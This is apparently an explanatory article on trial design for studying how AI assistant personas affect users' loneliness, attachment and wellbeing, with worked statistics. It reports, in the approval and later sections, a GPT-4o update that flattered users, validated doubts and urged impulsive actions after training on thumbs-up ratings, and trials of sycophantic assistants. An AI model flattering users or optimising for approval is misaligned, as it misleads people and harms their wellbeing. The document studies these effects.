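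Kirk and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. For six tests, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/6, the second with twice that, and so on. They count every result as significant up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, three results are significant under this procedure and one under Bonferroni.

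### Why approval and engagement are poor substitutes

Approval and time spent, which companies already record for every user, can miss harmful behaviour by a model if they are used in place of questionnaires. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o is an example. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

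Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare users given the new version with users of the old one. It also looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

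Random assignment didn't reveal the problem, because the A/B tests measured the wrong outcomes. The training had a similar weakness, since the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A model trained partly to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whatever else it does to users. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement, but a satisfied user can still be lonely. Neither post reports measurements of loneliness or wellbeing, so the episode doesn't show that the update made either worse.

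Data from another company suggest the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted. Users' ratings seem to reflect harm only after users have noticed it. But users rate few conversations, and the comparison can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

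Time spent using an assistant is even harder to interpret. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people with the engaging voice used the assistant for 6.16 minutes a day, while people with text used it for 4.35. The extra time could mean they enjoyed the voice, had begun to rely on it, or needed longer to listen than to read. Kirk and colleagues found that participants rated warm assistants 7.4 points more engaging than cold ones but no more helpful.

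User approval also barely reflects changes that matter only in a crisis, because even preventing a suicide would not change the average rating. When OpenAI tested summaries designed to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually, users showed no meaningful preference for or against them in everyday chats.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real one exists. For two equal groups, 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

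n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people. The table converts d to points using the standard deviation of loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial, 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4. Its last column assumes that researchers adjust for starting scores that correlate at 0.8 with final scores, which removes 64% of the variance.

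| Difference (standard deviations) | Difference (points of loneliness) | People per group | With adjustment for starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 6,280 | 2,260 |

The invented warm persona in the first section raised mean loneliness by 0.03. With a standard deviation of 0.77, detecting that effect would take about 10,300 people per group without adjusting for starting scores. Studying dependence takes more participants than studying loneliness, because new users have no starting dependence score to adjust for.

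These sample sizes count only people who finish the trial. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 1,570 finishers per group would have to recruit about 4,060 for each. Phang and colleagues had about 327 finishers for each of three personas, enough to detect a difference between two personas of 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.13 with the adjustment. A null result from a trial of that size would not rule out effects that matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users. Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health is much more informative because it largely rules out an average effect larger than 0.05 in either direction.

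### Rare harms behind an unchanged average

Even a precise null result describes only the average, so some people may still have been harmed. In the same trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to like their assistant less while growing sadder about the end of each week's conversations. There was one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm assistant rather than a cold one. The pattern is only an early sign of dependence, because Kirk and colleagues classified people by the direction of their trends, however slight.

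Severe harm can be too rare to show up in an average. Suppose a persona lowered the wellbeing of one user in a thousand by two standard deviations and left everyone else unaffected. Mean wellbeing would fall by 0.002 standard deviations, and a trial would need 3.9 million people per group to detect the change. A small benefit to the other 999 users would cancel out that fall.

Researchers worried about such cases have to count them directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides rates for planning a study. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly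 users was 1.2 million people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations, but a rate per conversation can't be used for a trial that counts people.

OpenAI's rates include distress that has nothing to do with AI, so they suggest how many cases to expect with an ordinary persona. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people affected under two personas, each group needs

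n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Weekly rate with the ordinary persona | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 50% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (suicidal planning or heightened attachment) | 15,700 | 52,200 |
| 0.07% (possible psychosis or mania) | 33,600 | 112,000 |

A trial of 1,000 people would probably yield one or two cases of heightened attachment in a week, far too few to compare personas. Following people for several months would reduce the sample sizes in the table if different users showed signs of attachment in different weeks.

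Detection errors increase the sample size needed. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If an automated classifier catches 80% of true cases of heightened attachment and wrongly flags one in a thousand unaffected users, the number of users needed to detect a doubling of such cases rises from 15,700 per group to about 30,500. A larger sample also can't correct for differences in what users disclose. If people confide more in a warm assistant, their conversations will contain more signs of distress even if they are no more distressed than other users.

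Smaller trials can measure declines that are serious but more common, such as a fall of at least 10 points on the WHO-5. Some people's scores will fall that far whatever persona they use. If 10% of people had such a fall with the ordinary persona, a trial would need about 1,770 people per group to detect an increase to 13%. A large trial could recruit that many people, and it could show that some users were doing markedly worse even if the mean score had not changed.

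## Assigning personas at random

The most direct way to separate a persona's effect from self-selection is to take the choice away from users. As the first section explained, a random draw gives the two groups the same potential outcomes on average. In particular,

E[Y(plain) | assigned warm] = E[Y(plain) | assigned plain]

The plain group's scores therefore provide an estimate of how lonely the warm group would have been with the plain persona.

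Random assignment makes the groups equal only on average, so any single draw leaves them slightly uneven. In the first section's invented population, the 30% of users who prefer warmth score 0.50 higher on loneliness than the rest, even with the plain persona. With 50 people per group, the share of such users typically differs between the groups by about 9 percentage points, which moves the difference in mean loneliness by about 0.05, more than the true average effect of 0.03. With 1,000 people per group, the typical imbalance is 2 points and moves the result by only 0.01. A larger sample reduces this kind of error, and an ordinary confidence interval already allows for it.

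### Dropout, spillover and drift

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become different if some kinds of users drop out more than others. Suppose 30% of users who wanted the warm persona but were assigned the plain one leave the trial, compared with 10% of everyone else. If users who want the warm persona tend to be lonelier, the plain group loses more of its lonely members, and the warm persona looks worse than it is.

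| Dropout, warm group | Dropout, plain group | Mean loneliness, warm | Mean loneliness, plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.180 | 2.150 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 16% | 2.180 | 2.125 | 0.055 |
| 16% | 16% | 2.193 | 2.125 | 0.068 |

In the last row, about 19% of the users who prefer plainness also leave the warm group. Both groups now lose 16% of their members, but the bias is larger than before because different kinds of users have left each group. Researchers usually check that dropout rates are similar, and this example would pass that check, so they should also compare the starting scores of the people who remain in each group.

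A participant can stop using the assistant without leaving the trial. An intention-to-treat comparison keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, whatever they do afterward, so it can include a man who stopped using his assistant after two days. Researchers still need his final questionnaire and should keep asking him for it.

Spillover occurs when the persona assigned to one participant affects someone in another group. If half the plain group lived with someone assigned the warm persona and became 0.02 lonelier as a result, the plain group's mean would rise by 0.01 and the measured effect would fall from 0.03 to 0.02. Researchers can assign whole households or schools to one persona, but they then need a larger sample. Spillover is less of a worry when participants are strangers from across a country, as they mostly are on online research panels. But researchers learn little from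 such a trial about effects on partners and friends who never enrolled.

Finally, the persona has to stay as assigned. If 20% of the warm group instruct their assistant to be plain and 20% of the plain group instruct theirs to be warm, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the true one, assuming these users respond like everyone else. Detecting it would then take 2.8 times as many people.

### Warmth in measured doses

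Kirk and colleagues designed their trial with drift in mind. Most experiments set a persona by writing instructions to the model, which users can contradict. This trial changed the model's internal workings instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, that pass through a stack of layers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

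steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and subtracting it made the other more probable. Relationship-seeking covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, confiding in users and showing an interest in them. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. The trial used a single model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, at five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

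Before the trial, 297 people took part in a calibration study. They read sample conversations, held live ones at strengths (λ) from −1.5 to 1.5, and rated each assistant on scales such as cold to warm and confusing to clear. Between −1 and 1, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while coherence showed no significant trend. The model showed signs of degrading at the extremes, so the trial excluded them.

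The team also simulated users who asked the assistant partway through a conversation to be a close friend or something more like a tool. At strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, the steered model's manner shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Models that relied on written instructions dropped by about 4 points when users asked for less warmth, which eliminated the intended difference. The test used stronger steering than the trial, so the trial's assistants may have been somewhat easier to shift. The unsteered model shifted about as easily as the instructed ones, so the main comparison excludes it and is between the two warm strengths combined and the two cold strengths combined.

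The 2,028 participants came from Prolific, an online panel of paid research volunteers, in proportions that matched the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to the assistant for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday and could miss one conversation a week. The study also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session, and dropout did not differ detectably between groups. The missing 9% matter little for large effects but more for very small ones. If dropouts in one group would have scored half a standard deviation below those who stayed, and dropouts in the other would have scored the same as those who stayed, the comparison would be off by about 0.045 standard deviations.

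On 100-point scales, people with warm assistants reported 6.04 points more separation distress, meaning sadness that the week's conversations were over. They felt 10.34 points better understood and relied on the assistant 2.71 points more. At the end, their stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future was 5.83 points higher (95% interval 3.20 to 8.46), after adjustment for their answers at the start. They also saw the assistant as about 14 points closer to a friend than to a tool. As the previous section reported, the effects on emotional and social health were close to zero. The interval for social health, which includes loneliness, was −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations. Higher scores mean better health, so any harm warmth did to social health was probably small on average.

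People may answer questionnaires about attachment politely, so the trial also included a behavioural check. After the last survey, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to their assistant. Participants received a fixed fee, so the extra time was unpaid. Around 44% stayed, and they had reported far more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). This supports the questionnaire as a measure of attachment. It is weaker evidence for the persona's effect, since warm and cold assistants received goodbyes at similar rates overall. Moderately warm assistants received the most, but the coldest one also received surprisingly many, perhaps because people were curious how it would respond. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest assistant felt worse about it afterwards, against 2% to 3.5% at the other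 levels of warmth.

### A curved response

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Judging by the calibration ratings, garbled replies are unlikely to explain the drop. People may find it off-putting when a program is effusive or claims to have life experiences.

To capture the curve, Kirk and colleagues fitted an equation with terms in λ, λ² and λ³. An invented equation of the same general shape shows why it matters:

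distress = 45 + 6λ − 3λ² − 4λ³

| Strength (λ) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 40.00 | 41.75 | 45.00 | 46.75 | 44.00 |

The two warm strengths average 45.375 and the two cold ones 40.875, a pooled effect of 4.5 points. But turning the ordinary model (λ = 0) up to full warmth would lower distress by 1 point, and turning it up halfway would raise distress by 1.75. The pooled effect helps show whether warmth matters at all. To decide about a particular product, a developer needs the points on the curve nearest to the product's present manner and the proposed one.

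To see where products fall on it, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28. Making such a model a little warmer would bring it closer to the strength at which attachment peaked. Newer models may score differently, so a developer would have to score its own.

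The early sign of dependence described in the previous section was about 4.3 percentage points more common among people given a warm assistant, or one extra case for every 23 people. This analysis was exploratory.

### What the warmth brought with it

Steering changed the model's tone and also made it more sycophantic, raising its average score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of strengths, so its assistants will have differed less, but the direction is clear enough. Participants with warm assistants probably also heard more agreement, so the 6-point rise in distress should be attributed to warmth and agreement together.

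A second limit is that people weren't randomly assigned to a single session or to repeated use. The researchers ran a parallel study in which 1,506 other people from the same panel talked to an assistant in one session and answered further questions about a month later. When offered the chance to say goodbye, 28% of them did, compared with 44% of those who had chatted for four weeks. Repeated exposure may explain the gap, but people who sign up for a month of daily chats may also be fonder of chatbots to begin with.

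The single-session study, however, assigned personas at random. In that study, a warm assistant had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later (0.63 points), compared with an effect of 5.83 points in the four-week trial. Participants in neither study chose their persona, so this contrast is more persuasive than the one between goodbye rates. But the four-week group answered on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group answered after weeks without any, so some of the 5.83 points may reflect a recent impression that would have faded. A study that randomly assigned both the persona and the number of sessions, with the same delay between the last conversation and the last questionnaire, would settle the matter.

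### Agreement with the tone held steady

If an experiment varies warmth and agreement together, separating their effects takes another trial. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied agreement and gave every assistant the same instructions on tone. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults had either a sycophantic assistant that affirmed their views, a neutral one that set out several perspectives, a challenging one that argued back, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations, each starting with no memory of earlier ones.

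All the assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o. Because models tend to agree with people by default, a second model call removed validating language from each of the neutral assistant's draft replies. This may also have made its replies slightly less warm, even though the instructions on tone were identical. The researchers checked samples of the conversations, and participants' ratings confirmed that the three assistants differed as intended in how much they validated and challenged people.

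People with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. Most participants still preferred to ask friends and family for personal advice rather than the assistant, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic assistant. Mood and other measures of emotional wellbeing did not differ.

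The 0.19-point difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The result survived their correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022), but it should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. The conversation topics also made an effect easier to find. Participants chose from 16 prompts about someone who was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers used these situations because uncritical support might do harm in them. Someone who mostly asks an assistant about recipes would receive less of that support.

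Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI's agreement makes other people less satisfying by raising the standard. Participants felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points with the neutral assistant, but by only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but it has weaker support than the fall itself because nobody randomised how understood participants felt. A separate experiment with 1,099 people tested another possible explanation, that a sycophantic assistant turns users against whoever they are complaining about. After one conversation, it had not made them blame that person more.

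Dropout was somewhat higher than in the British trial. Among people with an assistant, 15.7% did not complete all 12 sessions, and the rate was similar across the three personas. The analysis kept people in their original groups and handled missing answers with a method that assumes people who left resemble people who stayed and had given similar earlier answers. As the invented example above shows, that assumption could fail even with equal dropout, for instance if people who dislike flattery left one group and people who crave it left another.

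### Who would choose the sycophantic assistant

In a separate study by the same team, 500 people each talked briefly with all three assistants, labeled only A, B and C, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

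This establishes that sycophancy attracts people, but not that it attracts lonely people. It also doesn't show how sycophancy affects those who choose it, because the trial tracked social satisfaction in a different group. Suppose 54.6% of the trial's participants would have picked the sycophantic assistant, and that it raised nobody's satisfaction. If it harmed only those people, their satisfaction fell by about 0.35 points (0.19 / 0.546). If it harmed only the others, theirs fell by about 0.42 points. Both cases give the same trial average, a fall of 0.19 points. A developer deciding whether to offer sycophancy as an option would want to know which is true, since only people who chose it would get it.

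People chose after three exchanges with each assistant, so their choice may also be a poor predictor of which one they would prefer after a month. Participants in the British trial found warm assistants much more engaging than cold ones at first, but the difference later shrank.

### Memory of the user

A Google DeepMind trial tested memory, a persona feature that people might expect to create closeness. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had participants talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of its previous conversations with the participant. For another, it received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand. For a third, it had no information about the participant.

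In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot with every session, by 0.15 points a day. They also disclosed more and rated it more competent and more useful. By the end, they were more willing to say that people may seek care or friendship from chatbots. Averaged over the five days, closeness was only 0.025 points higher in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, around a mean of 4.2. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.28, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. The trial was designed to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations.

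Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drives most of the change. That is likely, but the study randomised only the type of personalisation, and everyone had five sessions. The assigned topic also changed each day, starting with the foundations of a good relationship, then affection, then personal boundaries. Some of the growing intimacy may reflect the order of topics, or people getting used to the questionnaire. The analysis covers only the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check. People who had warmed to the chatbot may have been more likely to finish, although dropout was under 10% and similar across groups.

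The groups did differ in a few ways. In the transcripts, disclosure appeared to grow faster in the memory group, by about 0.10 extra disclosures per session, though the researchers did not correct this exploratory result for multiple tests. Both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session. Memory can't explain this in the memory group, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. It did already have instructions about how to personalise, which alone may have changed its advice. Anyone who saw only the five-day average could have wrongly attributed the difference to memory.

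### Where the trials agree, and where they don't

In the two trials that changed the assistant's manner, the changes affected people's relationship with the assistant more than their general wellbeing. Warmth increased attachment but left emotional and social health roughly unchanged. Agreement made people more likely to turn to the assistant for advice but didn't change their mood. Neither trial supports the view that a warm or agreeable persona makes the average user unhappy within a month, or the marketing claim that it makes people happier. The DeepMind trial fits this pattern less well because its persona feature had little effect on any outcome, including closeness. Kirk and colleagues varied memory as well as warmth, and found that memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant.

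In the trials, people also changed over time regardless of which persona they got. Separation distress rose in both the cold and warm groups, and closeness grew even with a chatbot that had no memory. A developer who launched a new persona and saw attachment rise over the next month could easily attribute to that persona a rise that would also have happened with the old one.

The trials had conflicting results on whether people come to feel better understood. In the British trial this feeling declined by 1.70 points a week, and faster with warm assistants, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that it grew with both the neutral and the sycophantic assistant. The trials used different models and topics. Half of the British participants spent the month debating policy with an assistant instructed to argue for one side, which is unlikely to make people feel understood.

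The results for social life look inconsistent too. Satisfaction fell with sycophancy in the American trial, while the British trial's interval for the effect of warmth on social health almost excludes a decline. Both results could be right, because someone may find conversations with friends a little less rewarding without feeling left out or seeing them less. Agreement may also do some harm while warmth does some good, as in the invented factorial example earlier, so that an assistant which increases both shows no change. Distinguishing these explanations would require a trial that varies agreement and warmth separately and measures both loneliness and satisfaction.

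The two trials' findings on vulnerable users agree, but the evidence is weak. In the American trial, people with weaker social networks were not affected more than others. In the British trial, whichever assistant they had, people with poorer social health at the start expressed more interest in future AI companionship, and heavy AI users grew more attached to the assistant. But of 104 tests for whether a companion-like assistant (a warm one used for personal conversations) affected some kinds of people more than others, none was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This looks more like vulnerable people being drawn to AI in general than like warmth affecting them especially strongly. However, such tests need far more participants than tests of an average effect, so both trials could have missed a moderate difference.

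### Are paid, scheduled chats anything like real use?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that they apply to people who choose to talk to a companion. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that such people would pick their own topics and vary how much they talked. The objection has several parts, some stronger than others.

Payment is the least serious concern. Some participants were perhaps sad on the last Friday because they were losing a source of income. But both groups earned the same, so this would raise distress in both and largely cancel out when they are compared. The trials also included people who do use AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. In the British sample, 33% had done so in the past year, and 8% did so weekly.

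A more serious problem is that most participants were not such people. Suppose warmth harmed only the 8% who seek this kind of support every week. An average decline of 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health, the largest within the British interval, would then mean a substantial decline of about 0.63 standard deviations among them. The trial had around 160 such people spread over five strengths, too few to detect a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation. Its null result is therefore good evidence about the general public but weak evidence about the users developers worry about most.

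The amount of use also matters. Twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes in a month, a total that someone who talks to an assistant for an hour every evening passes within four days. The five-day trial involved 75 to 100 minutes. Longer use could strengthen the effects or make them fade, and three or four weeks of data aren't enough to tell which.

An appealing assistant could make people lonelier by getting them to use it more, at the expense of friends or sleep. Fixing the number and length of sessions mostly prevents this, because the warm and cold groups then spend about the same time talking. In the MIT and OpenAI voice trial, by contrast, people had some say over how long they talked, and those with the engaging voice used it for longer. Fixed sessions are a sensible way to learn whether warmth changes people when usage time is equal, but they will understate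 the effect of a warm product if most of the harm comes from extra use.

So the objection weakens the reassuring results more than the worrying ones. Attachment grew among members of the public who were paid to take part, had not asked for a companion and used it for only a few minutes a day. People who seek one out are probably at least as susceptible, although they might be less so if they have a clearer idea of what a chatbot is. The absence of harm to health may well depend on the short daily use and a mostly untroubled sample.

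A developer can meet much of the objection by running the trial inside its product. It would invite users to take part, assign each a persona at random, and let them talk about whatever they liked, as much or as little as they wanted. It would email questionnaires to everyone, including people who had stopped opening the app. The developer would give up some control, because more people would drop out without the daily payment and some would switch to a competitor's assistant whose manner they preferred. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their use of other AI systems, and their results held when they adjusted for it. A product trial should collect the same information, because if users assigned a plain assistant get warmth elsewhere, the trial will understate how much the plain and warm personas differ in their effects.

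## Why adjusting for chosen usage undoes randomisation

A developer that runs a trial inside its own product will know how many minutes each person used the assistant. Minutes of use are a post-treatment variable, meaning they are measured after assignment and the persona may have changed them. Adjusting for such a variable can bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed. So if one persona attracts more use, comparing people who used their assistants for the same length of time is usually not a fairer test. The trial by MIT and OpenAI is a useful case because its two versions handle usage differently and report different results.

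### Two versions of one trial

The trial's 981 participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for 28 days, with instructions to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three assistants: ordinary ChatGPT in text, a voice-only version with a neutral, professional manner, or a voice-only version that was more expressive in both wording and intonation. They crossed these with three types of conversation. Some people could discuss anything they liked, some received a daily personal prompt (for example, to reflect on what they were most grateful for), and some received a daily impersonal one (for example, how historical events shaped modern technology). Of the participants, 69.6% had never tried ChatGPT's voice mode and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

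Participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The text average was less than participants had been told to spend. Individual averages ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28.

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues predicted each week-four outcome from the assigned assistant, conversation type, starting score, age, gender and daily minutes of use. With daily minutes held equal, both voice assistants looked better than the text one.

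| Outcome | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Every coefficient in the table was statistically significant. In further models that let the effect of each assistant vary with minutes of use, the advantages of voice faded with longer use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. In the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang and colleagues also reported that the benefit of voice held when controlling for usage.

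The October 2025 revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, leaves usage out of its main models. Its abstract reports that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions", and that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes regardless of condition. The estimates still suggested worse outcomes with text, but this could be due to chance.

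The abstract gives no reason for the change, and usage may not be the only difference between the two analyses. If the March coefficients are in points on the loneliness scale, the p-value of 0.005 for the neutral voice implies a standard error of about 0.014. But groups of about 327 people should give a standard error of around 0.036, even after adjustment for starting scores. With a standard error that large, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.10 points, so its null result doesn't rule out a benefit from voice as small as the one reported in March.

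### A voice that seems to protect people

An invented trial shows how adjusting for usage can make an effect appear where there is none. The trial gives 100 people a text assistant and 100 a voice assistant. Half of each group is vulnerable and has a loneliness score of 3.0, and the other half scores 2.0. Neither the assistant nor the time spent with it changes anyone's score, but the type of assistant does affect how much people use it. With text, half the vulnerable people become heavy users and none of the others do. With voice, which is more appealing, all the vulnerable people and half the others become heavy users.

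| | Text | Voice | Apparent effect of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 3.00 (25 people) | 2.67 (75 people) | −0.33 |
| Light users | 2.33 (75 people) | 2.00 (25 people) | −0.33 |
| Everyone | 2.50 (100 people) | 2.50 (100 people) | 0.00 |

The full voice and text groups are equally lonely, but voice looks protective among both heavy and light users. The heavy text users are all vulnerable. The heavy voice users are 50 vulnerable people and 25 others, so their mean is (50 × 3.0 + 25 × 2.0) / 75 = 2.67. Voice has moved some less lonely people into heavy use and the remaining vulnerable people out of light use, which lowers average loneliness in both subgroups.

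A regression on these data would give voice a coefficient of −0.33 and heavy use a coefficient of +0.67, the same signs as in the March results. Voice raises the share of heavy users by 50 percentage points, from 25% to 75%, so its total effect is zero (−0.33 + 0.67 × 0.50 = 0).

Random assignment guarantees that the whole voice group and the whole text group would have been equally lonely, on average, with text. It guarantees nothing about the heavy users within each group:

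E[Y(text) | assigned voice, heavy use] ≠ E[Y(text) | assigned text, heavy use]

Suppose two people in the real trial each talked to the assistant for five minutes a day, one by text and the other with the engaging voice. Five minutes is above average for text and below average for the engaging voice, so the text user was fairly keen and the voice user fairly reluctant. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text will look worse at equal minutes even if it does no harm.

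The March results on conversation type allow a rough check of this explanation. People given personal prompts talked for 5.12 minutes a day, against 6.02 for those with a free choice of topic, so among people with equal usage, the personal-prompt group should also have been the keener users. The explanation therefore predicts that they would be lonelier and more dependent. They were lonelier (+0.03) but less dependent (−0.06), so selection into heavy use could account for some of the March findings but probably not all. In the revision, the effects of personal conversation were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

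Selection can also make a persona appear to become harmful with heavy use. If all the vulnerable people assigned to voice in the invented example used it heavily and none of the others did, heavy voice users would average 3.00 and light ones 2.00. That gap of 1.00 would be larger than the gap with text, which would still be 0.67. Fitting the kind of model that Fang and colleagues used for the neutral voice would then suggest that heavy use does more harm with voice than with text, although neither causes any harm.

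Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as the March models did, would fix the problem in the original example, because the starting score there identifies exactly who is vulnerable. It would not help if the difference arose later. Suppose everyone starts at 2.0, and half of them are about to have a bad month, perhaps after a break-up, that will raise their score to 3.0 whichever assistant they have. If they turn to the assistant as the vulnerable people did above, the table of final scores is the same, and adjusting for starting scores can't correct it because everyone started with the same score.

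With the same pattern of use, a mildly bad month is enough to produce an apparent benefit of 0.04. The affected people need to end only 0.12 points lonelier than the rest, which is about one point on one of the questionnaire's eight items. The real assistants probably changed people's use less sharply than the invented ones, in which case the hidden difference would have to be larger.

### Comparing people as assigned

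The standard remedy is the intention-to-treat comparison, which ignores how much anyone used the assistant. In the example, it gives the correct answer of zero. It also matches the decision a developer usually faces, since a company that releases a voice can't control how long people talk to it. Researchers can still report minutes of use as an outcome, and the MIT and OpenAI trial provides good evidence that voice increases them.

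The revised analysis is still not quite an intention-to-treat comparison, because it covers only the people who finished the trial. If the assistant affects who stays, finishing is also a post-treatment variable.

### What the heavy users can tell us

The link between heavy use and poor outcomes drew the most attention from readers. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* lists among the study's most significant findings that heavy users were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence. In the same piece, Fang asks whether loneliness drives use or use drives loneliness. The trial can't answer that because participants chose how much time to spend, which makes the comparison between heavy and light users observational even though it comes from an experiment.

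Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, made this their main objection to the March version. They consider it plausible, if not likely, that people who were already lonely or vulnerable used the chatbot more, and conclude that the data do not support claims of harm. They are right that the link could run in that direction, and the adjustment for starting loneliness only weakens their objection, because people's circumstances can change during a month and questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly.

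Their proposed repair is to analyse change scores, meaning each person's final score minus the starting one, in place of final scores adjusted for starting ones. This does less than they suppose. Write the March model, leaving out its other terms, as

final = a + b × start + c × minutes

and subtract the starting score from both sides:

final − start = a + (b − 1) × start + c × minutes

The coefficient on minutes, c, is the same in both, so modelling change makes no difference if the starting score stays in the model.

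The critique illustrates the problem with an invented participant, Jonny, a heavy user whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. Ophir and colleagues say the model would link his heavy use with his final score, which is still high, and not with his improvement. But the model compares his final score with the one it predicts for someone who started where he did. The average starting score was about 18 and the coefficient on starting score was 0.88, so the prediction for Jonny is about 30. He finishes 8 points below that, so his heavy use would count in the chatbot's favour.

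Dropping the starting score from the model does change the answer, because it fixes b at 1. This assumes that, if use had no effect, the starting gap between heavy and light users would have persisted in full. Sometimes that is the better assumption. Suppose heavy users are lonelier by a steady 0.50 points, use has no effect, and a fifth of the variation in starting scores among similar users is random noise. Adjusting for the noisy score removes only four-fifths of the gap, so heavy use appears to raise loneliness by 0.10. The change score correctly gives zero, so Ophir and colleagues would be right in this case.

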